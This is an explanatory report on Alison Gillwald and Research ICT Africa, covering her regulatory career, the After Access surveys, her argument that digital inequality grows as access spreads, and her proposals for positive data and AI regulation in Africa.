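# Alison Gillwald, Research ICT Africa and AI governance

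## Who is Alison Gillwald, and what is Research ICT Africa?

Alison Gillwald is a South African researcher on communications policy and a former telecommunications regulator. She founded Research ICT Africa (RIA), a think tank in Cape Town that studies digital policy, regulation and data governance in African countries, and was its executive director until 30 June 2025. (ICT stands for information and communication technology.) She is also an adjunct professor at the University of Cape Town. Her best-known claim is that digital inequality grows as more people come online. In recent years she has raised the same concern in debates about how governments should regulate data and artificial intelligence.

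Pria Chetty, a specialist in technology law and digital policy, succeeded Gillwald as executive director on 1 July 2025. According to Research ICT Africa's *Pria Chetty assumes role of Executive Director from 1 July* (2025), Gillwald gave up all executive functions and stayed on as a Distinguished Fellow. A later biography, Tech Policy Press' *Alison Gillwald*, gives her title as Emeritus Distinguished Fellow. Other biographies are out of date, including the University of Cape Town's *Prof Alison Gillwald*, which still lists her as executive director.

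### From regulator to researcher

Gillwald studied African politics and journalism at Rhodes University, then took a master's degree in politics at the University of Natal and later a doctorate at the University of the Witwatersrand in Johannesburg. Research ICT Africa's biography gives the fullest account of her career. Around the time of South Africa's first democratic elections in 1994, she sat on the advisory board of the Independent Media Commission, which was meant to ensure that the media covered the parties fairly. In 1995 she set up the policy department of the Independent Broadcasting Authority, the country's first independent broadcasting regulator. There she coordinated the Triple Inquiry, which covered the viability of public broadcasting, local content, and companies that owned more than one kind of media.

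In 1997 she joined the founding council of the South African Telecommunications Regulatory Authority (SATRA), appointed by President Mandela through the new Parliament. SATRA had to implement the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which gave the industry its own regulator and opened the mobile market. After a term there she moved to the University of the Witwatersrand, where in 1999 she founded the LINK Centre (Learning Information Networking and Knowledge) to train people quickly for policy and regulatory work in southern Africa. RIA developed within that centre.

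Telecommunications regulators work on licences, prices and the terms on which a dominant company must let rivals use its lines. Gillwald's later stress on markets and access seems to come from this training, because she was already arguing along these lines in 2003. That year she spoke to Waldick (2003) for *The Best Policy*, a feature in the magazine of Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC), a public funder of research in poorer countries. She complained that African governments were borrowing their telephone rules from the Global North, the richer countries, mostly in Europe and North America. (The Global South and the Majority World are overlapping terms for the poorer countries, where most people live.) Northern schemes for universal access had typically given one company a monopoly in return for a duty to serve everybody. By 2003, those schemes existed to connect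 the last 5% of the population, whereas in Africa, she said, 90% had yet to be connected to the fixed-line network.

Investors had made a similar mistake about mobile phones. They judged customers by average revenue per user, counting only the calls each customer made. On that measure, Gillwald told Waldick, "you would not invest in the continent". A Ugandan minister, Isaac Musumba, gave an example of what the measure missed. He had bought a mobile phone for his father, who lived in a village 180 kilometres from the city, on the understanding that it was only for receiving calls. A neighbour then paid to use it, the house became a kind of telephone centre, other villagers bought phones, and people began calling buyers in town to compare prices for their maize. Prepaid cards made this possible, since a family could stop spending whenever money ran out, and Gillwald put prepaid customers at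 70% or more of the total. She wanted "African solutions that are at least there alongside the other options", the other options being those of the World Bank and similar bodies.

Another early episode, a competition case, brought both her research and her funding before a court. In 2002 South African internet companies complained to the Competition Commission about Telkom, the former state monopoly. Telkom was the only supplier of the lines they needed and also competed with them for customers. They said Telkom refused to lease them some lines, restricted what they could do with others, and charged them more than it charged the customers of its own rival service. In February 2003 the Commission hired four LINK Centre consultants, including Gillwald. Its investigators drew heavily on the consultants' report, adopting some of the recommendations word for word, and a year later the Commission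 sent the case to the Competition Tribunal.

Telkom went to court to stop it, alleging bias. Some of the complainants had given the LINK Centre money, two leaders of their industry associations sat on its advisory board, and the consultants had criticised Telkom in public before they were hired. Gillwald had written of Telkom's "unchecked dominance" and its "chilling effect" on internet providers. The High Court sided with Telkom, but the Supreme Court of Appeal reversed the decision. Judge Malan (2009), in *Competition Commission v Telkom*, noted that the centre had also taken money from the government and from Vodacom, a company half owned by Telkom, and that Telkom had declined a request for funds. Industry donations were small compared with the grant from IDRC. Malan found that the Commission was entitled to consider partisan material and that no reasonable person would infer bias from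 its use of the report. The ruling allowed the Commission to proceed but did not settle whether the report was right about Telkom. Gillwald said under oath that the authors' views rested on research.

### What RIA does

RIA started as a network. *Africa E-Access & Usage Index*, a set of slides Gillwald prepared for the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications, lists 13 member institutions, most of them universities, each responsible for one country. The LINK Centre hosted the network and IDRC funded it. Its first work, in 2003, was two baseline studies. One compared what governments had promised for the sector with what had happened. The other, published as *Fair Access to Internet Report* (Gillwald, 2004), looked for links between policy, regulatory practice, prices and the share of people online. It found such links, but other factors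 far outweighed them. Gillwald concluded that supply-side analysis, the study of what companies offer and regulators permit, was too limited to explain how the sector was developing.

So the network began to collect demand-side data by asking people about their own use of services. Researchers borrowed from the design of the World Health Organization's immunisation surveys, which were cheap to run. They used the latest census as their sampling frame, divided each country into the capital, other towns and rural areas, and drew clusters of 30 households within each. Larger or more diverse countries got more clusters, so the target was 2,250 questionnaires in Nigeria and 900 in Namibia. Interviewers recorded each household's members, income, water supply and appliances, then asked about fixed, public and mobile phones and the use of cybercafés. They also asked why people had given up a phone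 and what stopped them from making more calls. The network planned 20,250 interviews, but money and time ran short and the teams completed about 16,500, in nine countries.

Later rounds covered more countries, and the World Bank's data catalogue lists nationally representative RIA household surveys in 17. The surveys supplied data that was hard to get elsewhere. According to IDRC's *Acacia 2006-2010 Final Report* (2010), African governments reported to the ITU so patchily that its figures could be two or three years old, and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, had no demand-side data for Africa until it began to draw on RIA's. The surveys found that communications made up between 7.1% and 16.7% of African households' spending, compared with 2.5% in OECD countries, and most respondents said they would call more if calls were cheaper. These surveys were the forerunners of After Access,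 the series on which Gillwald now bases her argument about digital inequality.

Besides surveys, RIA does policy research and advises governments and regulators. In 2009, for example, the Namibian authorities wanted to know whether the fee that mobile networks charged each other for completing calls was too high. A high fee keeps calls between networks expensive. The usual method was to hire international consultants to model the operators' costs, which is slow and costly. RIA instead compared the Namibian fee with the results of cost studies already done elsewhere and found it far above cost, and the regulator cut it by almost half. South African members of parliament and then the communications ministry took up the finding, and mobile operators there also agreed to cuts.

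This account comes from IDRC, which funded the research and was reporting on its own programme. In *External Review of the IDRC Acacia Program*, outside reviewers Pare, Ofir and Miller (2010) were less positive about the programme as a whole. They rated its publications good to high in quality but thought its strategies for influencing policy had had limited effect.

Research ICT Africa now works on more than telephones. Its *Projects* page lists an index of mobile prices, measurements of internet performance, and studies of digital identity, elections and disinformation. It also lists C3SA, a cybersecurity centre that RIA runs with the University of Cape Town, Oxford and a Norwegian institute, and training for southern African regulators.

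### Age, legal form and money

Sources give different ages for RIA. In its biography of Gillwald, RIA calls itself "30-year-old", which would mean it was founded in about 1995, before the LINK Centre existed. That figure fits her career in regulation much better than it fits the organisation. RIA's organisational profile refers to two decades, while On Think Tanks' directory entry, *Research ICT Africa*, gives 2009 as the founding year.

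The last two are easy to reconcile, because RIA began as a research network in about 2003 and became a legal entity in 2009. The network was at work by 2003, when its members contributed to the report on internet access that the LINK Centre presented at a United Nations summit in Geneva that December. By 2008 it had moved from its host to the Edge Institute in Johannesburg, according to *research ict africa* (2008), a weak source because it is a blog post that repeats the network's description of itself. RIA's registration number is 2009/017831/08, and South African company numbers begin with the year of registration. It is a not-for-profit organisation under section 21 of the old Companies Act, which covered associations of this kind.

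IDRC's funding made it possible. In its 2010 report, IDRC called RIA the "largest and oldest" research grantee of Acacia, its programme on technology and development in Africa. Pare and colleagues put RIA's allocation for the 2006–2011 phase at $8 million, the largest of 13 networks and about an eighth of the budget. (These are probably Canadian dollars, which IDRC used in reporting on the programme.) Some of that money went on to partners in other countries. RIA also lists the Swedish development agency, the Open Society Foundation, Mozilla and the Shuttleworth Foundation as donors, and it takes commissions from the World Bank, the African Development Bank and several United Nations agencies.

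The Gates Foundation's *Research ICT Africa* (2021) records a more recent grant of $2,999,490, made in October 2021 for surveys of digital inclusion with a focus on gender. It was to last 62 months, until roughly the end of 2026, at an average of about $580,000 a year. RIA's profile lists donors without amounts, so the two grants indicate the organisation's scale but not its annual budget. Nationally representative household surveys are expensive to repeat, and the grants show how far RIA's have depended on foreign money.

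### The university post

Gillwald's adjunct professorship is in the Nelson Mandela School of Public Governance, which is part of the University of Cape Town. She earlier held the same title at the university's business school. At the Mandela School she convenes a doctoral programme on the digital economy and society, which Tech Policy Press describes as covering digital and data governance. RIA also offers postgraduate education and executive training for regulators through the school. This continues, in another form, the work she began at the LINK Centre in 1999. The university's data service, DataFirst, holds RIA's survey data under the heading *Research ICT Africa*.

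She already held the post in 2019, when the Global Internet Governance Academic Network, an international association of scholars, elected her deputy president. UCT News (2019) reported that she was the first African on the network's executive and had campaigned on a promise to bring in more researchers from the Global South, who had been largely absent.

### The handover and the work on AI

Succession had long been a concern for networks like RIA. IDRC's programme officers had discussed what might happen if power stayed with "a single charismatic leader", and RIA had appointed regional coordinators early on to spread responsibility. In January 2025, RIA named Chetty as executive director designate, with six months to work alongside Gillwald before taking over. Gillwald, who was also on the board, explained the choice in Research ICT Africa's *RIA welcomes Pria Chetty as Executive Director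 Designate*. She had wanted "an Africanist and a humanist" with the nerve to argue in global forums, and had not thought the job needed a "digital policy guru". She described RIA itself as the work of dozens of people across the continent over 20 years.

RIA was working on AI before the handover, partly through Gillwald's projects for the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental body. Under Chetty, its most visible AI work has been Africa Just AI, a project to build evidence for AI policy that starts from people's rights. The project's 2026 conference brought together more than 50 African researchers, policymakers and regulators, and four research fellows then drew lessons from it for governments in southern Africa. In Research ICT Africa's *Governance beyond ethics*, the fellows call for a law requiring developers to make AI systems traceable, so that a person harmed by an automated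 decision can find out what went wrong and who is liable. They also call for models that handle African languages properly, and argue that ethical principles achieve little while nobody asks who controls the infrastructure. Outside RIA, regulators, judges, parliamentarians and campaigners applied the project's Framework of Inquiry to the African Union's AI strategy at a school on internet governance in Accra from 27 October to 1 November 2026. A participant wrote in APC's *Voices from AfriSIG 2026* that the framework made them ask who benefits, who bears the costs and who decides, but that several of its areas of inquiry overlapped, so the same findings kept coming up under different headings.

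## Why does Gillwald say that digital inequality grows as more people come online?

Gillwald argues that digital inequality increases as more people come online, because some can use the internet far more productively than others. She calls this the digital inequality paradox. The digital divide is usually measured by counting who is connected, which she thinks is misleading because the divide then appears to close as the count rises. Research ICT Africa's presentation *From digital divide to digital inequality* (2017) had already described the idea as the "connectivity paradox". Gillwald (2024) sets out the argument at length in an essay for *Global Information Society Watch*, written ahead of a United Nations review of the World Summit on the Information Society. At that summit, held in 2003 and 2005, governments promised an information society that would include everybody.

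### The argument

At the time of the summit, people often said that Manhattan had more connected households than all of Africa. Governments and development banks saw a shortage of infrastructure and set out to supply it. Later they turned to the price of services, and then to "meaningful access". This term first meant enough bandwidth to do something useful, and more recently it has also covered digital skills and local content. Gillwald accepts that these ideas were broader but thinks connectivity remained the main concern.

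Coverage and access grew, and the technology changed. A basic phone does much the same for everyone who has one, so the inequality that matters is between people who have a phone and people who don't. How much someone benefits from the internet depends on things such as their device, how much data they can afford, their education, and whether they have a job or business in which it is useful. Some users have all of these, but many people in the Majority World are "barely" online, "passively using tiny bits of data to communicate intermittently".

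New technologies then widen this gap. Online banking, remote work, selling through a platform and now AI all require a decent connection and some skill, so they benefit people who already use the internet productively and do little for those who are barely online. People who are offline can end up worse off than before, as employers and public offices come to expect everyone to be connected. Gillwald's example is the pandemic, when billions of people could not move their work, schooling or welfare payments online. People who are offline also leave few traces in the data that companies use to build automated systems, which adds to their disadvantage.

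Gillwald thinks digital inequality rises with access. She does not want fewer people connected, since she regards connection as a precondition for equality. She thinks governments can only manage this paradox, and that nobody can eliminate it while the underlying inequalities in society persist.

Gillwald's complaint about a narrow focus on connectivity applies better to policymakers than to researchers. *Revisiting digital inclusion* (2022), a review from the University of Oxford's school of government, describes how studies of digital inclusion expanded beyond differences in access to include the quality of access, affordability and skills.

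### What the After Access surveys found

Her evidence comes mainly from After Access, RIA's surveys of who uses digital services, how they use them, and why others do not. *After Access 2018* (Gillwald and Mothobi, 2019), written with Onkokame Mothobi, a colleague at RIA, reports on 13,644 households and individuals interviewed in 10 African countries in 2017 and 2018. As in its earlier surveys, RIA sampled urban and rural census areas, then households within them, and then chose one person aged 15 or over at random from each household. Partner organisations ran the same survey in Asia and Latin America.

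Only 28% of people used the internet, and the share ranged from 53% in South Africa to 9% in Rwanda. Among men, 33% were online, compared with 23% of women. In towns the share was 44%, compared with about 16% in the countryside. Differences were largest by education: 1% of people with no schooling were online, compared with 7% of those with primary education, 37% with secondary and 86% with tertiary.

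Rwanda best supports Gillwald's view that infrastructure is not enough. Its 4G network covered 95% of the population, and a gigabyte of prepaid data cost $2.39, against $7.84 in South Africa. Yet Rwanda had the fewest people online. Of those who were offline, 42% had no suitable device and 33% found the service too expensive, even at that price. Across all 10 countries, the most common reason for being offline was not knowing what the internet was, which applied to 31% of non-users. Another 23% lacked a device and 16% did not know how to use one to get online. Cost was a greater concern for people already online, 36% of whom named the price of data as the main limit on their use.

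Among users, 55% spent most of their time online on social media, 21% on education and 15% on work. About 6% did microwork, which is small paid tasks found through a website or app. These figures fit Gillwald's picture of passive use but may exaggerate it, because Gillwald and Mothobi count WhatsApp as social media. The survey could therefore record a trader who takes orders on WhatsApp all day as socialising rather than working.

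The next round, in 2022 and 2023, covered seven countries according to Research ICT Africa's *After Access 2022 survey*, although Gillwald gives the number as eight in her essay. Ethiopia joined, while Lesotho, Mozambique, Rwanda and Senegal dropped out of the comparison. RIA interviewed at least 1,000 households in each country, plus one person from each household. *After Access 2022-2023* (2024), a set of slides RIA presented at the AfriSIG school, reports that 38% of people were online. That is ten percentage points higher than in the previous round, but the two figures are not directly comparable because the countries changed.

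Nearly all internet users (97%) were on social networks, but far fewer used the internet in ways that bring a direct economic benefit. Among those online, 19% of men and 15% of women did online work, and 29% of men and 22% of women used government services. Small businesses showed a similar pattern. In South Africa, 65% of firms with up to ten employees had a smartphone but only 38% used the internet for business. In Ethiopia, the figures were 26% and 5%.

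Lack of skills or awareness held back 48% of respondents. Data costs were still the main limit for people already online, even though dollar prices had fallen sharply. Between late 2016 and the third quarter of 2024, the price of a gigabyte fell from $2.80 to $0.62 in Nigeria and from $2.24 to $0.58 in Ghana, though both currencies also lost most of their value against the dollar over those years.

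Research ICT Africa is still publishing from its 2022-2023 After Access round, the latest it listed as of March 2026. A January 2026 report from that round, *After Access 2022-2023*, found that lack of electricity, smartphones and skills kept many people out of platform work.

### Women, men and poverty

The surveys also made Gillwald wary of the usual comparison between women and men. She prefers an intersectional analysis, which looks at how sex combines with class, race, location and other sources of disadvantage. When RIA modelled the survey data, education and income were the main determinants of internet use, and women in the surveyed countries have less of both on average. Gillwald concludes that poverty, lack of education and lack of employment explain the difficulty of getting online far better than sex does.

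An average for all women therefore combines a salaried graduate in Accra with a subsistence farmer who has never been to school, and is of little use to a government deciding whom to help. The analysis also affects the choice of remedy. Cheaper handsets, free public Wi-Fi and better schooling would help women disproportionately, even if not designed for them, because women are overrepresented among the poor.

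However, "explain" has a statistical meaning here. If parents pay for a son's schooling before a daughter's, the difference in education is a result of how they treat girls, and a model that holds education constant hides that part of the problem. RIA's interviews have also found causes other than money and schooling. Its paper *Bridging the gender digital divide*, which draws on 162 interviews and three focus groups in Ghana, attributes the divide to gendered norms as well as economic exclusion and geography. RIA also identified cultural barriers to having a device in more than 1,000 interviews and focus groups in Ethiopia, Ghana, Nigeria and Uganda, which it presented at a 2026 session described in ITU's *Beyond the Access Gap*.

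By 2022 South Africa's gender gap in internet access had almost disappeared, yet Research ICT Africa's *Digital Africa post the Pandemic* (2024) still found significant differences between men and women in what they did online. This supports the distinction between access and use at the centre of Gillwald's paradox, though it doesn't show that the differences in use were growing.

### Why Gillwald wants public statistics

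Most countries cannot do this kind of analysis because they have only supply-side data, meaning phone companies' records. Most African customers are prepaid, so a company knows how many SIM cards are active but not how many people use them. In a 2018 article that TechCentral, a South African news site, republished from *The Conversation*, Gillwald explained that people carry a second SIM to get a signal where their main network has none, or to make cheaper calls to other networks. She put the average at two SIMs per person, though the survey report's averages range from 1.2 to 1.6, depending on the country.

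Regulators pass these counts to the ITU, whose figures go into most international rankings. The ITU recorded 139 mobile subscriptions for every 100 people in Ghana in 2016, while RIA's survey the following year found that 74% of people aged 15 or over owned a phone. Gillwald and Mothobi describe the official data as biased upwards. That is true of phones in most of the countries they compared, but their results for internet use are more mixed. The ITU figure was much too high for Rwanda (20% against 9% in the survey) but too low for Lesotho, Nigeria, Senegal and Tanzania.

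SIM counts also do not record income, education or sex, so they cannot show which groups are offline. A national average cannot show this either. In South Africa, just over half the population was online in 2017, but that figure combined high earners, who all used the internet, with a low-income majority, most of whom did not. Gillwald wants governments, development banks and UN agencies to pay for regular demand-side surveys and publish the results as official statistics. She argues that the gap is currently filled by private studies, which are often conducted with the industry's interests in mind and do not have to meet the standards of a national statistics office.

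She goes too far when she writes that "we simply don't have the data". The World Bank has compared digital access across social groups using the Demographic and Health Surveys, which many African countries run with foreign support. Afrobarometer, the public opinion survey network, has also studied the subject. But data broken down by sex is scarcer in Africa than almost anywhere else, according to the EQUALS Research Coalition's *Sex-disaggregated ICT data in Africa*, and figures on access are easier to find than figures on use.

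Gillwald also blames donors. In the 2024 essay she says they have diverted attention and money from basic digital inequality, and from measuring it, to the governance of data and algorithms. She argues that the two subjects belong together because people who are not online are also missing from the data. She gives no figures for the shift, and RIA received a large grant for surveys in 2021. Still, a survey costing millions of dollars is plausibly harder to fund than a report on AI.

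### Whether inequality has grown depends on the measure

Gillwald does not specify how she would measure digital inequality, and whether it grows or shrinks can depend on the measure. In an invented example of 100 people, 10 are online at first and gain 1 unit of benefit each. Some years later, those 10 gain 10 units each, another 50 have come online and gain half a unit each, and the other 40 are still offline and gain nothing. The gap between the top and the bottom has grown from 1 unit to 10.

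The Gini coefficient, the most common measure of income inequality, gives the opposite result. It runs from 0, when everyone has the same, to almost 1 in a large group when one person has everything. To calculate it, take the average difference between all possible pairs of people (counting each person's pairing with themselves) and divide by twice the average gain:

- **At first:** the average difference is 0.18 and the average gain is 0.1, so the Gini is 0.18 ÷ 0.2 = 0.90.
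- **Later:** the average difference is 1.95 and the average gain is 1.25, so the Gini is 1.95 ÷ 2.5 = 0.78.

People are much further apart than before, but the total has grown even faster, and the top 10 now have 80% of it instead of all of it, so inequality across the whole population, as measured by the Gini coefficient, has fallen. Among users alone, the Gini has risen sharply, from 0 when the first 10 had all gained the same to 0.63. The paradox therefore holds for the absolute gap and for inequality among users, but not for relative inequality across the whole population. Gillwald mostly writes about the difference between productive and passive users, which suggests that she means the first two.

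### What the surveys can show about change

Gillwald also makes a causal claim, writing that data-driven technologies "have exacerbated inequality over the past two decades". The After Access surveys cannot establish this. RIA draws a new sample for each round and does not appear to go back to the same people, so the surveys cannot show whether someone who came online in 2015 later fell behind a neighbour. They also record what people do online much better than how much they gain from it. Even the trend in use is unclear, because the main figures for 2017–18 show where users spent most of their time, while those for 2022 show whether they did an activity at all.

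The rounds can show whether gaps in access between groups widened. The table has RIA's estimates from the AfriSIG slides. RIA seems to have divided the difference between two groups by the national rate of access, so a gap can exceed 100%.

| Country | Gender gap 2012 | 2018 | 2022 | Urban–rural gap 2012 | 2018 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethiopia | 106% | no survey | 52% | 289% | no survey | 167% |
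| Ghana | 91% | 41% | 27% | 78% | 76% | 42% |
| Kenya | 60% | 36% | 23% | −1% | 146% | 58% |
| Nigeria | 48% | 59% | 54% | 40% | 74% | 75% |
| South Africa | 36% | 16% | 2% | 57% | 45% | 23% |
| Uganda | 116% | 29% | 57% | 125% | 148% | 110% |

Between 2012 and 2022 the gender gap narrowed in every country except Nigeria, and the urban–rural gap narrowed in four of the six. Kenya's urban–rural figure for 2012 looks like a mistake, since the 2018 report has the same −1% for phone ownership. Nigeria is therefore the only clear case where both gaps widened.

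The 2018 report contains some evidence that digital inequality grows, but it is confused. Gillwald and Mothobi write that Mozambique's urban–rural gap in internet use rose from 33% to 77% and then 84% as more people came online, just after describing it as falling from 100% to 88%. They also conclude that gaps shrink as use grows in countries where urban and rural areas are about equally developed. If so, the result depends on how unequal a country was to begin with, and the paradox is not a general rule. They summarise cautiously that existing inequalities are "simply being mirrored online – and arguably amplified". The surveys provide good evidence that inequalities are mirrored online, but whether they are amplified is arguable.

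Other surveys point to gaps that persist as access grows. Women in sub-Saharan Africa were 36% less likely than men to use mobile internet in 2022, a gap little changed since 2017, according to GSMA's *Closing the mobile gender gap in Sub-Saharan Africa*. The GSMA is the mobile operators' trade association, so this is industry data of the kind Gillwald distrusts. In Afrobarometer's *Africa's digital divide is closing*, van Wyk-Khosa, Ndumbu and Krönke (2025) concluded that the divide in access was closing but that participation in the digital economy remained highly uneven. They too call the digital economy a paradox, but they mean that it could either reduce or increase inequality.

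There is also good evidence that poor people gain from being connected. In the 2017–18 survey, 43% of people in towns had a bank account, compared with 19% in the countryside. Mobile money, which works on a basic phone, was spread much more evenly, at 23% and 19%. Hjort and Poulsen (2019), in *The Arrival of Fast Internet and Employment in Africa*, used the gradual arrival of undersea cables to compare places that got faster internet with places that did not. Employment rose where the connection improved, including among less educated workers. Bahia and colleagues (2024), in *The Welfare Effects of Mobile Broadband Internet*, followed the same Nigerian households over several years, which After Access cannot do. As mobile broadband reached these households, their consumption rose and fewer were below the poverty line, with much of the improvement in rural areas.

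Gillwald could reply that none of this contradicts her, because the poor can gain while others gain more. In the invented example, all 50 newcomers are better off but much further behind the top 10 than they were at the start. Nigeria may be a real example. Broadband reduced poverty there between 2010 and 2016, but over roughly the same period, according to RIA's figures, rural areas fell further behind towns in internet access.

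## What does Gillwald want from data and AI governance, and why not copy existing rules?

Most data and AI laws forbid companies and governments to collect personal data without good reason, leak it or use it to discriminate, and let a regulator fine them if they do. Gillwald calls this negative regulation. In her 2024 essay, she accepts that countries need it, but she also wants positive regulation, which gives people and firms access to things they lack. Her examples include affordable broadband of decent quality, access to public data, government procurement that favours excluded groups, and data commons, which are pools of data that many people can use under shared rules. Much of this is economic regulation (rules on competition, prices and access to markets), the field in which she began as a telecommunications regulator.

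A negative rule, for instance, stops a mobile operator from selling a customer's call records. A positive rule might require the operator to release anonymous figures on how people move around a city, so that the council can plan bus routes and a small firm can build a transport app.

Gillwald applied the distinction to AI in a 2024 brief for T20 Brasil, the think tanks advising the G20 group of major economies that year. Gillwald, Rodrigues and colleagues argue that international AI guidelines mostly protect first-generation rights, such as privacy and free speech, and neglect second-generation rights, such as education, health care and a decent standard of living. For example, a bank's AI system could keep every applicant's data safe and still refuse loans to everyone from a poor district. Gillwald and her colleagues call for mandatory data sharing, antitrust action coordinated between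 countries, and enforceable limits on how much data firms collect. European privacy law already includes such limits, so negative and positive regulation partly overlap.

### The Global Partnership on AI projects

*Data Justice Policy Brief* (Gillwald, Howson and colleagues, 2022), written for the Global Partnership on AI, is the fullest statement of this position. Gillwald led the project with Dewey Murdick of Georgetown University, and wrote the brief with Kelle Howson of RIA and two researchers from IT for Change, an Indian organisation. Data justice is the view that data governance should distribute benefits, representation and power fairly as well as prevent harm.

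Their argument starts with how data becomes valuable. One person's records are worth very little, but a company that combines millions of them can find patterns, train AI systems and sell predictions. It can often do this even after removing every name, when privacy law mostly stops applying. The profits go to a few places. The brief cites a United Nations estimate that American and Chinese companies made up over 90% of the market value of the 70 largest platforms, while Africa and Latin America together had 1%.

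The brief makes ten recommendations. People and communities should have rights to benefit from their data, to take part in governing it, and to be represented in it accurately or stay out of it. Governments should update competition law to stop dominant firms hoarding data, and support trusts and cooperatives that manage data for their members. They should also provide skills, internet connections and computing power to people who lack them. Platform workers should be able to take their ratings to other platforms, because a driver who cannot is tied to one app. The other recommendations cover disclosure of how AI systems use data, redress for harm, local adaptation of rules, and national control over data combined with international cooperation.

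These are goals more than rules, and Gillwald and her co-authors leave the details to each country, including how to calculate a community's share of a company's profits and who may speak for the community. According to Research ICT Africa's *Putting data justice into practice* (2022), the brief was the basis for "Can AI be rights-preserving, ethical and still unjust?", a session at the partnership's Tokyo summit.

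Gillwald later led a second project for the partnership, with Juan David Gutiérrez of the Universidad de los Andes, on the public registers in which governments list the algorithms they use. *Algorithmic Transparency in the Public Sector* (Arriagada and Garrido, 2024) presents its recommendations. The project found 75 active registers, 37 of them in the United States, where a presidential order had required federal agencies to list their uses of AI. Most registers covered only a few systems and gave too little information to evaluate them. The registers were supposed to inform the public, but mainly officials and researchers used them.

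Arriagada and Garrido advise governments starting a register to agree on a minimum set of information, publish it in open formats that allow comparison between countries, and check what their laws on secrecy and access to information already require. They also conclude that no single model suits every country. Chile's register was voluntary and a university ran it on a tight budget, while Britain relied on mandatory guidelines and the EU on legislation. According to CEIMIA's *Algorithmic Transparency in the Public Sector*, the project's next phase included refining the British template. Gillwald evidently does not object to borrowing tools from the North if the borrower can adapt them.

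### Why imported rules may not work

Gillwald objects to copied data and AI rules much as she objected to borrowed telephone rules in 2003. Research ICT Africa made this argument in a 2023 submission on the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation that UN member states adopted in September 2024. Gillwald is the first of the submission's 15 authors. They write that the usual approach to data governance depends on three conditions: a democratic government that respects rights, institutions able to enforce rules, and citizens with enough education and income to use their rights. Many poorer countries do not meet all three. They add that large parts of the world also lack the institutions to create and regulate competitive markets.

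Ethiopia, for example, may copy a law without the institutions behind it. In *Strategy as Governance*, Yilma and Wodajo (2025) describe a draft Ethiopian AI law that resembles the EU's AI Act, with risk-based rules and a ban on certain systems. The draft gives regulatory powers to the Ethiopian AI Institute, which also develops and markets AI products, so the institute would be regulating its own competitors.

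Gillwald returned to the subject in June 2025 at the Internet Governance Forum, a UN meeting. In Digital Watch's transcript, *Open Forum #71 Advancing Rights-Respecting AI Governance and Digital Inclusion* (2025), she says that debates about data flows rely on "very individualised notions of privacy" and pay too little attention to collective harms. In Africa, where more than half the population is offline, she thinks these harms come mainly from exclusion. She also says that 70% of data traffic flows out of Africa and only 30% comes in, so free flow across borders would preserve an unfair position. She gives no source for the figures, and traffic is a poor measure of value because one film takes up more bandwidth than a great many payment records.

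Some of her colleagues go further. Research ICT Africa's *Beyond fairness* calls on Africans to adapt imported governance models and, where necessary, "rework them entirely". The organisation's *Rewriting the rules for an era of Just AI*, written after its 2026 conference, makes the strongest demands, including citizen-led councils with legal power to suspend harmful AI systems, regional computing centres, and community ownership of language data. *Global Summit on AI in Africa* (Chetty, 2025) is milder and reflects on a meeting in Kigali that highlighted the need for data governance suited to local conditions.

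Gillwald sees a role for global rules. In the 2024 essay she calls the World Summit on the Information Society and the Global Digital Compact "likely our only hope" for mobilising the cooperation needed to address digital inequality. A national regulator can do little about a platform based abroad unless other countries help. The T20 brief adds that without coordination, large technology firms can push countries to compete by weakening their rules. But Gillwald also doubts that consensus-based forums can overcome powerful interests, and she points out that global agreements take effect only where national governments can carry them out.

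### What a European-style privacy law would change

Suppose a market trader who buys prepaid mobile data in small bundles lives in a country that adopts a law modelled on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. She can now ask a mobile company what personal data it holds about her, have mistakes corrected and take a copy elsewhere. If the company leaks her records, she can complain to a regulator. She may benefit even if she has never heard of the law, because a company that fears fines will take more care of everyone's data.

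However, the regulator needs time to deal with her complaint. South Africa's law takes a broadly similar approach, and Mukelani Dimba of the country's Information Regulator says the agency has about 100 staff to oversee more than three million data processors, or roughly 30,000 per employee. Khusoko (2026), which reports these figures, also mentions a $279,000 fine against the justice department rather than a company.

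Even perfect enforcement would not make the trader's data bundles cheaper. Her right to a copy of her records is of little use, since she can do little with one person's data. The company can remove her name, combine her records with those of other traders and sell what it learns without owing her a share. But a lender that uses the resulting patterns to decide whether to give her a loan needs details about her, so the privacy law applies again. Gillwald and her co-authors acknowledge in a footnote to the data justice brief that applying a pattern to an individual requires data about that person.

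A local start-up that wants to offer loans to market traders needs the payment histories of thousands of people, which a mobile money company already has. The privacy law adds to the start-up's costs and, at most, obliges the mobile money company to transfer the records of individual customers who ask. It may even give the company a respectable reason to refuse to share the data.

A positive rule would open up the combined data, with safeguards for privacy. The data justice brief suggests giving groups, such as a city's ride-hailing drivers or a region's farmers, rights over this data. Research ICT Africa's *Data, AI and society* (2020) offers a simpler option, which is to let regulated companies release their historical data in usable form instead of paying universal service levies, which the author considers ineffectual.

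Europe's Digital Markets Act also gives businesses access to the data they generate on large platforms, and its Data Act gives users of connected devices similar access. An African government could copy these laws too. Gillwald and her co-authors, writing when the Data Act was still a draft, thought such measures would achieve little because each user gets only their own data. Still, their complaint is partly about which European rules other countries have chosen to copy.

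### Is data a public good?

In economics, a public good is something one person can use without leaving less for others, and that no one can keep others from using. Street lighting is a standard example. Gillwald argues that data has both properties and calls it "naturally non-excludable", but a company can exclude everyone else by keeping data on a private server. She acknowledges this but replies that such barriers are not inherent in data. The 2022 brief more accurately calls data an "impure public good", one from which people can be excluded.

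Gillwald compares open data to free-to-air television. A broadcaster could encrypt its signal and charge for it, so free viewing is a result of policy, as is open data. Her argument for access does not depend on data being naturally open. If serving another user costs almost nothing, excluding that user wastes something valuable.

Deciding who pays to produce the data is harder. Household surveys are expensive, and a company has less reason to collect data if it must give it to competitors. In its submission to the UN, RIA warns that Africans may bear the cost of producing data that AI companies then use without contributing anything, and that powerful private firms can make the most of open data. Indigenous communities may want to restrict access for similar reasons. To protect against this, a data commons needs conditions on who may use it, so it has to be excludable to some extent.

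### Does including people in datasets cure bias?

Gillwald writes that the "primary way to deal with bias" in large commercial datasets is to give marginalised groups access to digital infrastructure and services, so that the data represents them better. This works when the problem is missing data. *Advancing a More Global Agenda for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Anthony, Sharma and Noor, 2024) describes how Tanzania's government wanted to use AI to decide which roads to repair. Existing systems failed because developers had trained them on smooth American and European roads, so the government and outside scientists built a new one with labelled images of Tanzanian roads.

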